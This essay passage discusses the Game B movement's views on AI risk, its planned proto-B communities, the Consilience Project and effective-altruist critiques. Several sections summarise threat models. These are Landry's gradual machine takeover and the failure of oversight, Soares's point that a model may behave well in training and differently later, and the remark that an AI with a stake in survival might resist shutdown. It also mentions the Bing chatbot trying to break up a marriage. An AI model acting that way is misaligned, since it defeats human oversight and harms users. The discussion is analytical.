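Hall's alternative is an "intimate" AI. It would run on hardware in its owner's home, learn from the owner's life and respond to nobody else. It would screen out scams and propaganda, much like Rutt's proposed "info agent". Because it could serve only someone who knew what they valued, it would also have to act as a kind of wisdom coach. Hall believed this was already affordable, since friends of his were running R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a large computer of their own. He also expected people to prefer it, because a model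 that knew its owner well would be more useful than a general one, even for writing software. The claim about software is doubtful, since knowing a programmer's personal history does little to help find a bug.

Rutt, who decided at 11 that religion was bunk, asked whether 150 people could have a soul in Hall's sense without any god. He suggested they might agree on a short list of principles, such as improving human well-being while leaving room for nature, and revise it as they learned. Hall replied that such a principle would be their god, just as the Athenians worshipped wisdom as Athena. He said groups that claim to worship nothing are either worshipping something without admitting it or coasting on inertia. Rutt objected that he accepted only rules of thumb, not foundations. Hall told him that trust in rules of thumb was his foundation, and Rutt conceded that he could accept this.

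Hall won the exchange by using "worship" very broadly, and this weakens his larger case. If worshipping any shared principle is enough, a secular charter can count as a church, and his argument gives no reason to choose Christianity.

His claim about humanity is stronger than its religious language might suggest. Suppose three people rank three policies for AI:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
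|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ban | Regulation | Free market |
| Ben | Regulation | Free market | Ban |
| Cara | Free market | Ban | Regulation |

Two of the three people prefer a ban to regulation, two prefer regulation to a free market, and two prefer a free market to a ban. Majority voting gives no consistent answer even though each person's preferences are consistent, so an AI system told to do what "the group" wants has no clear instruction to follow. But the same thing can happen in a village or a congregation, and Hall would have to explain how communion prevents it.

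The larger difficulty is misuse. Even if a million AI systems were each perfectly loyal to their owners, one owner could want to start an epidemic. Hall thinks ethical people will naturally cooperate, and that intimate AI will help its owners become ethical. But a person can have clear, consistent values and still be cruel. Rutt wanted each agent to belong to a network of other agents that its owner trusted, and he asked whether any of this could happen before a few companies or one machine took control. Hall said it could, and that whether it would was a spiritual question.

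### Landry: why good design may not be enough

Landry calls his argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical stuff a thing is made of. The argument doesn't depend on a machine wanting to hurt anyone. He explained it to Rutt in *EP 183* of The Jim Rutt Show, recorded in March 2023, and his explanation can be reduced to four premises.

1. Machines and living things need different conditions. Factories make machine parts at temperatures from about 500°C to well above 1,500°C, and computers run best somewhere cold, dry and sterile. People need water, mild temperatures and other living things.
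2. Machines will replace people in the economy, first in physical work and then in thinking. People will then have less and less power to insist on the conditions that they need.
3. Variation and selection act on machines too. Designs that are better at lasting, spreading and getting more of themselves made will become more common, whether or not anybody intended it.
4. No system of correction can keep up with this for ever.

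Landry concludes from these that a world of self-sustaining machines will drift, over centuries, towards conditions that kill all life. He distinguishes this from the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky fears. He doubts that would happen overnight, but he thinks an arms race could lead there. For instance, an army might give autonomous weapons the goal of winning a war, and they might make more of themselves to achieve it.

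The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Ordinary industry also needs conditions that harm people, and companies that ignore the harm often grow faster, but governments can make them clean up. Landry must show that such correction is bound to fail with AGI. He says it would require people to know what goes into the system, model how it works, predict what it will do, judge whether that is safe, and stop it if it isn't. They would have to do all five to the sort of standard regulators set for aircraft, and he thinks they cannot do any of them that well.

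Landry bases his argument mainly on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science showing that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. He compares the problem to a message from aliens that might be harmful to read, when the only way to find out is to read it.

Rutt objected that engineers cannot prove a bridge will never fall down either, yet they can make the risk acceptably small. Landry answered that engineers have good models of how a bridge responds to wind and weight, and nothing like that for AI. Rutt then suggested sending a model a million test questions and studying the answers. Landry replied, more convincingly, that an AI system's output changes the world it later learns from, as when people publish a chatbot's answers online and the next model trains on them. Tests done today may therefore be of little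 use in predicting how the system will behave after years of such feedback.

Rice's theorem proves much less than Landry needs. It rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can choose to build only programs that they know how to check. They have already proved important properties of some compilers and operating systems. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, which is a serious practical problem but not proof that it can never be done.

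Another option is to build an AI system that shares people's aims and have it monitor the others. Landry says the same theorem applies to machine oversight. But an overseer doesn't have to predict everything if it can notice damage and repair it, so safety depends on whether repair improves faster than new dangers appear. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure starts at one in 1,000 each year. If it never changes, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37%. If it halves every century, the chance of surviving for ever is about 82%. Landry doesn't show that the risk can't fall this way.

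Some of his supporting figures are also imprecise. He told Rutt that if energy use kept growing as it had over the past thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's in less than 400 years. That would require more than a billion times today's energy use, which would take about 900 years to reach even if use grew tenfold every century. Four centuries of growth at that rate would bring the oceans close to boiling, so his broader point stands. Rutt replied that growth that cannot continue will stop. He proposed limiting everyone to about 4,000 watts, roughly what he thought people in Portugal used.

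Landry wants people to stop handing their choices to machines. He wants small groups to learn to make wise decisions together, out of care rather than for rank or payment, and then to find ways to do this on a large scale. They would use technology to repair nature, perhaps by raising mountains in North Africa to bring rain to the desert. Rutt liked the idea but thought the timing was hopeless, because at most a few hundred thousand people were working on anything like it and a far more powerful model might be only a year away. He wondered whether humanity, like a 12-year-old who has found a machine gun in the attic, should stop until it had grown up.

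### Raising machines and training monks

Vervaeke teaches at the University of Toronto and is known for *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a 2019 series of 50 online lectures. He argues that when religion declined in the West, people lost both a set of beliefs and the practices, such as prayer, contemplation and shared ritual, that had helped them grow wiser and feel connected to each other and the world. He sees loneliness, despair and conspiracy theories partly as symptoms of this loss.

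Vervaeke's scientific work is about how a mind picks out what matters from everything it could attend to. He thinks living things can do this because they have to keep themselves alive, so some things matter to them. Language models get this ability from the people whose writing they learn from. In *Mentoring the Machines*, written with the editor Shawn Coyne, he proposes that people treat advanced AI less like a tool and more like a child. Its makers would give it a real stake in the world and teach it to care about truth and to notice when it is fooling itself. A machine that loved wisdom would have its own reasons to be good, which rules imposed from outside could never give it. People would also have to become wiser, because the AI would learn from what they do, as a child learns from its parents.

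Soares raised a problem for any plan of this kind when he spoke to Rutt. Natural selection in effect trained humans for one thing, passing on their genes, and they ended up loving sugar and inventing contraception. In the same way, an AI system that behaves well during training may have picked up tastes that make it behave differently once it is much cleverer. Children are a misleading comparison, because they are born with brains that evolved to bond with their parents. Vervaeke's proposal may also add to the danger, since a machine with a stake in its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off.

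Soryu Forall, a teacher ordained in the Zen tradition, founded the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) in northern Vermont, where residents combine long hours of meditation with talks about the end of the world. Annie Lowrey reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Forall wanted more people to follow the Buddhist path, wanted to influence the people who make technology, and hoped to find out whether monks could build the Buddha's insight into AI itself.

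Hall also puts his hopes in the people who build AI. He told Rutt that the power lies with the talented people who joined companies like OpenAI to make something good, and that they could choose to leave. Such people are scarce, so it would matter if enough of them left. But the multipolar trap applies here too, since an engineer who leaves on principle makes room for one with fewer doubts.

### Can advanced AI be made good at all?

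These remedies would conflict with one another. Under Soares's treaty, people could run existing models on more than eight H100 chips only if inspectors could monitor the chips. Hall recommends running DeepSeek's R1 at home, but the full version takes up about 671 gigabytes and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Anyone running it on such chips would therefore need more than eight, though compressed versions need far less memory. Rutt's priests could switch the machine off. If Vervaeke is right that a machine must have a life of its own to become wise, Landry would regard building a wise one as the start of the disaster.

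Rutt asked Soares how well researchers would have to understand a model's inner workings before Soares would worry less. An answer could settle part of the argument. Soares had complained that nobody could yet explain why an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a reporter in 2023 and tried to break up his marriage, and newer models were perhaps a hundred times larger. If researchers could explain such behaviour in today's models and reliably correct it, Rutt would have good reason to keep building, and Vervaeke would have a way to check whether his pupils had learned anything. Landry would still doubt that the correction could last for centuries, and Hall would ask whose values the researchers were correcting it towards.

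## What has the movement built, and are its critics right?

Most of the movement's remedies for AI need people to cooperate far better than they do now. Game B members planned to learn to do this by living in proto-Bs, small communities inside present society. They have described these communities in some detail, but there is little sign that anyone has built one. The wider network has mostly produced podcasts, essays and research papers.

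### How a proto-B would work

According to *A Journey to GameB*, a proto-B could start with about ten people, and the most successful might eventually have millions. It would contain smaller units of 150 people, possibly called "Dunbars", in which adults who know each other would handle local matters such as housing and food. Members could live together on shared land, or keep their homes and jobs and share a school, childcare, dinners and some of their money. Either way, living costs should fall, and no member in good standing should ever be homeless or friendless.

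The plan is realistic about how much a new community can do. The course advises most proto-Bs to use ordinary hospitals for serious illness and to buy food from local farmers, because farming is hard and pays badly. It also suggests that members decide together, as the Amish do, which technologies to refuse, perhaps smartphones or ad-funded media.

Each community would have a "membrane", a set of rules about what may enter and leave. In a video from Rutt's show, summarised by TubeGraph, crossing the membrane takes some effort, which helps keep the group coherent, but everyone must be free to join and leave. Rutt told Denizen that communities should settle these rules before they build any software. His model was the internet, which beat its rivals because its designers got one simple protocol roughly right. Shared rules for trade and migration would also distinguish proto-Bs from ecovillages,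 which he saw as one-offs. A group that had learned to run a good school, for example, would publish its method as an "X-in-a-box" for others to adapt.

Free exit matters most because, according to the course, some proto-Bs will fail and bad leaders will capture others. Members may also use psychedelic drugs and other powerful practices, which gurus have long exploited to control their followers. But the home, job, savings and children's school that would make a proto-B worth joining would all belong to the community, so members couldn't easily walk out. The right to leave would be of little use unless they could take their savings with them and had somewhere to go. Under the course's proposal, other proto-Bs could take in these "refugees", but only once there were several.

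### Would better cooperation win?

Members expect to beat Game A through collective intelligence. Rutt thought this depended on coherence, the effectiveness a group gains from shared models, values, trust and good faith. He told Denizen that he could often reach it with one other person, but that it was harder among three people and harder still among four. For a Zoom meeting of 25, he said, "forget about it". The number of relationships may explain the difficulty, since two people have one to maintain, 25 have 300, and 150 have 11,175. A community can divide into small teams, but then it has to coordinate them, which is what companies employ managers to do. Rutt hoped technology might help at larger scales, but found the attempts so far disappointing.

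The early group also planned to fund Game B by "parasitizing" Game A, winning its competitions and spending the proceeds on Game B. *A Journey to GameB* suggests that coherent groups could run excellent consulting firms, scrupulously honest car repair shops and the best bars in town. They might even run advertising agencies, though this would be cynical work for people who themselves avoid advertising. The movement's wiki, which Rowson quotes, has a gentler version, in which cooperative systems win through "manifest appeal" and voluntary participation.

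Hall's point about rivals who copy a society's inventions also applies here. If honest car repair is profitable, ordinary garages can copy it, which would be good for drivers but leave Game B with no advantage. Members would need to show that coherence comes from a way of life that competitors can't copy.

Some older communities have lasted while organising work or daily life differently from their neighbours. The Mondragon cooperatives, which began in the Basque Country in 1956, employ about 70,000 people, so worker-owned firms can survive in ordinary markets for generations. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to roughly 400,000, mostly by having large families. They limit technology far more strictly than most Game B members would. But neither group has begun to replace the society around it, and both rely on that society for law and defence.

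### The timetable

The course puts the first proto-Bs in 2021 or 2022. "Early Game B" would follow in about 2045, when two or three million people would live in a territory where no nation-state had authority over them. The full civilisation was still due in about 2090.

By December 2026, nobody seems to have started a community that clearly fits the description. When Rutt spoke to Denizen, younger members still felt they needed to create proto-Bs. The most complete institutional design in the course is the constitution Dan Funk and Meghan Williamson wrote for a makerspace, or shared workshop, in Staunton. It is based on a council of guilds, and Virginia's regulators and the US tax authorities accepted it. Other groups could reuse the document, but running a workshop is much easier than running a community where people live.

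A delay of a few years would hardly matter in a 70-year plan. The required growth rate is a bigger problem. If a first community of 150 people opened in 2027, membership would have to double about every 15 months to reach 2.5 million by 2045. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity, Hall's model for this growth, expanded by about 40% a decade. At that rate, 150 people would take roughly 290 years to become 2.5 million.

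Early Game B would also need land that no state controlled. According to the course, it could get this land through a failed state, a revolution, or a political party that took power and gave up the state's authority. A small community of good neighbours can do little to bring about any of these.

### The Consilience Project

The network's most substantial writing on technology and government comes from the circle around Schmachtenberger. The Gurteen Knowledge Blog (2021) noted in June that he and his colleagues had launched the website of the Consilience Project. Rutt described the project on The Jim Rutt Show as part journalism and part education. The Civilization Research Institute, an American non-profit, publishes it. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* lists Schmachtenberger under strategy, Zak Stein, who works on psychology and education, as an editor, and Alex Randall, a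 former British official, under policy.

The articles carry no bylines because the team wants readers to judge the content rather than the author, and wants writers to be able to tell the truth without risking their careers. It also rejects advertising, paywalls and donations from anyone who wants to influence the content. But the subjects range from warfare to education, and without bylines readers can't tell whether a writer knows the field. The institute promises to publish its tax returns, which would show how much money it receives, but American charities generally don't have to name their donors in the public version.

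The project's *Technology Is Not Values Neutral* argues that tools change what people value, whatever their designers intended, and that designers should study these indirect effects while developing a product. This would catch some harms early, but the effects that matter most are often the hardest to predict. Schmachtenberger's book-length *Development in Progress*, which Jonah Wilberg discusses in *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, disputes the optimistic histories of Hans Rosling and Steven Pinker. It argues that people live longer without living better, and that the optimists leave out downsides such as the growing risk of global catastrophe.

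The Consilience Project has slowed down but has not closed. Second Renaissance's directory entry *The Consilience Project* dates it from 2021 to 2022, but the project still promises occasional articles. Its parent body, the Civilization Research Institute, has kept working. The institute's *Reality Check* (2025) has about 20 pages of argument and many more of notes and graphs. It argues that humanity's past successes offer no adequate precedent for dealing with the new catastrophic risks. The institute also circulates some white papers privately, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*. These may have influenced people in power, but outsiders cannot check.

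### Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology

Schmachtenberger's ideas have also spread through Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. The two appeared together on Joe Rogan's podcast in November 2021, and Schmachtenberger has been a guest on the Center's own podcast. In a TED talk in April 2025, Harris argued that giving everyone powerful AI without limits leads to chaos, and that concentrating it in a few hands leads to dystopia. He wanted a "narrow path" between them, where power comes with matching responsibility. This is very close to Schmachtenberger's third attractor.

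Their organisations are separate, however. Harris is not on the Consilience Project's team list, and the Center works more conventionally. Its staff have advised on lawsuits by parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths, including one filed against OpenAI in August 2025, and they want laws that make AI companies liable for harmful products. Courts and legislatures can act on these demands. Liability would also change what is profitable for companies, as Schmachtenberger wants, without requiring a new civilisation first.

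### Vagueness, talk and money

Even people who liked Rutt complained that Game B was vague. One friend, commenting on Rowson's obituary, recalled a roast of Rutt at which the guests wondered what Game B was and said it had to be more than a meme. Laurenson was exasperated enough to avoid most of the online discussions, but she kept meeting Game B people in all sorts of fascinating settings. The movement may have worked better as a way for interesting people to meet than as a plan.

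Hall defended the vagueness by telling Denizen that the wiki's descriptions are like stars to a sailor, useful for direction but not the destination. Members also need to know how much progress they have made. They could measure it without agreeing on a definition, by checking whether a proto-B lowers its members' living costs and keeps them all housed.

Hall is tougher on people who talk instead of acting. He thinks simulating something is much easier than doing it, and that people can win admiration for building Game B without building anything. In his view, many intentional communities fail because their founders care too much about what looks good "on the brochure". He would rather people started with what is in front of them, such as becoming better parents or behaving decently on Twitter. He says parents make good experimenters because they won't put up with much nonsense from a community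 that helps raise their children. The advice is sensible, but millions of people outside the movement already try to be better parents, so following it wouldn't show that Game B adds anything.

*The Sense-Making Web* praised the scene's understanding of local community, which one reader found strange because its members mostly met online. The reader also noted that Hall's discussions of the future of governance seemed to include nobody with experience of local government. The reader suggested learning from student unions, and pointed out that effective altruists had funded work that led Fargo and St Louis to adopt approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. A defender answered that most of the scene's local projects had not really started yet. That was a fair reply during the pandemic, but it is much weaker in 2026.

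The charge of elitism has some basis in the movement's own advice. *A Journey to GameB* tells future members to pay off their debts and build up savings, because moving to a proto-B without sound finances will be very difficult. People with debts and insecure jobs have the most to gain from a community that guarantees them a home, but are the least able to follow this advice. The course acknowledges that a lack of money should not keep out valuable people, but offers only "some clever thinking" as a solution. A community of selected members would also be a poor test of whether everyone else could live that way, because healthy, solvent and unusually cooperative people would probably do well under almost any rules.

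Hall and Schmachtenberger have also had a commercial interest in making people more capable. Both held posts at Neurohacker Collective, which sells Qualia, a range of supplements that began with pills meant to improve thinking. Big Think's *Jordan Greenhall*, which uses Hall's earlier surname, lists him as co-founder and chief executive, and Stefanotti introduced him in the Denizen interview as the former chief executive and current chairman. Unbeatable Podcast's *Neurohacking and How It Can It Improve Your Quality of Life* (2016) describes Schmachtenberger as a member of the company, and the notes to the company's own podcast, *Collective Insights*, list him as head of Qualia research and development. By August 2024 the company had become Qualia Life Sciences, with James Schmachtenberger as chief executive, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast Collective Insights*.

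The marketing sometimes appealed to the movement's hopes. Wellness + Wisdom's *Emotional Resilience, Nootropics & Outsmarting The Modern World* offers a discount code for Qualia and reports that Daniel Schmachtenberger believed the product was helping to lay the groundwork for a better planet. Stefanotti told Hall she had assumed from his job that he wanted to upgrade people first. He replied that he cared less about creating superhumans than about healing people so that they returned to an ordinary human baseline.

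There is no sign that either man did anything improper. Their stake in the company is a good reason to want independent evidence when they recommend cognitive enhancement, but it has little bearing on Schmachtenberger's views on arms races.

### What rationalists and effective altruists make of it

Effective altruists try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good they can. Many of them, like many rationalists, work on AI safety. Like people in the liminal web, they fear a global catastrophe and blame competition for much of the danger. Rationalists call the multipolar trap "Moloch", after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

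Effective altruists and liminal thinkers differ more in how they work. Effective altruists usually take problems one at a time and compare them by how big, neglected and solvable they are. They like forecasts, experiments and measurable results, and their work on AI has produced technical research and detailed policy proposals. Liminal thinkers study how problems make each other worse, and place more trust in introspection and long conversations. *The Sense-Making Web* observes that podcast guests have an incentive to be nice because they want to be invited back. The post counts this in the scene's favour, but the same incentive discourages guests from telling hosts they are wrong.

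People who worry about the metacrisis argue that making one company's AI safe achieves little if its rivals keep racing, and that governments that tackle each new danger separately may end up with enough surveillance to create a tyranny. Sceptical effective altruists answer that one cure for many problems is less plausible than several specialised cures, and that nobody can tell whether efforts to change a whole culture are succeeding. Some also think AI is advancing too fast for cultural change to arrive in time.

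A rough calculation shows where they differ. Suppose five independent dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%. A specialised project has a 50% chance of removing one danger completely, while a successful project on root causes would halve the risk from all five. The root-cause project is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 18%. Now suppose that AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other four dangers have a 2% chance each. If the specialised project targets AI, the root-cause project is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 81%.

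People who think AI is by far the greatest danger therefore have good reason to work on it directly. Schmachtenberger's best reply is that the 50% is too generous, because direct work on AI will keep failing while the race continues.

In *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg (2025) tries to combine the two approaches. He thinks the idea of a metacrisis can help researchers set priorities, though he acknowledges in *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* that its theorists rarely develop detailed policies. He wants more research on how AI worsens other risks, and as much effort to prevent authoritarian control as to prevent disaster. That would mean more work on AI that helps people deliberate and cooperate, and on how someone could use AI to stage a coup.

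Wilberg notes that AI governance researchers had already begun work on most of this, so his proposal would mainly change how much attention each subject gets. That could still matter, because researchers who gave the authoritarian danger equal weight would examine every safety plan, including Rutt's priesthood of the power supply, and ask who could remove the people in charge.
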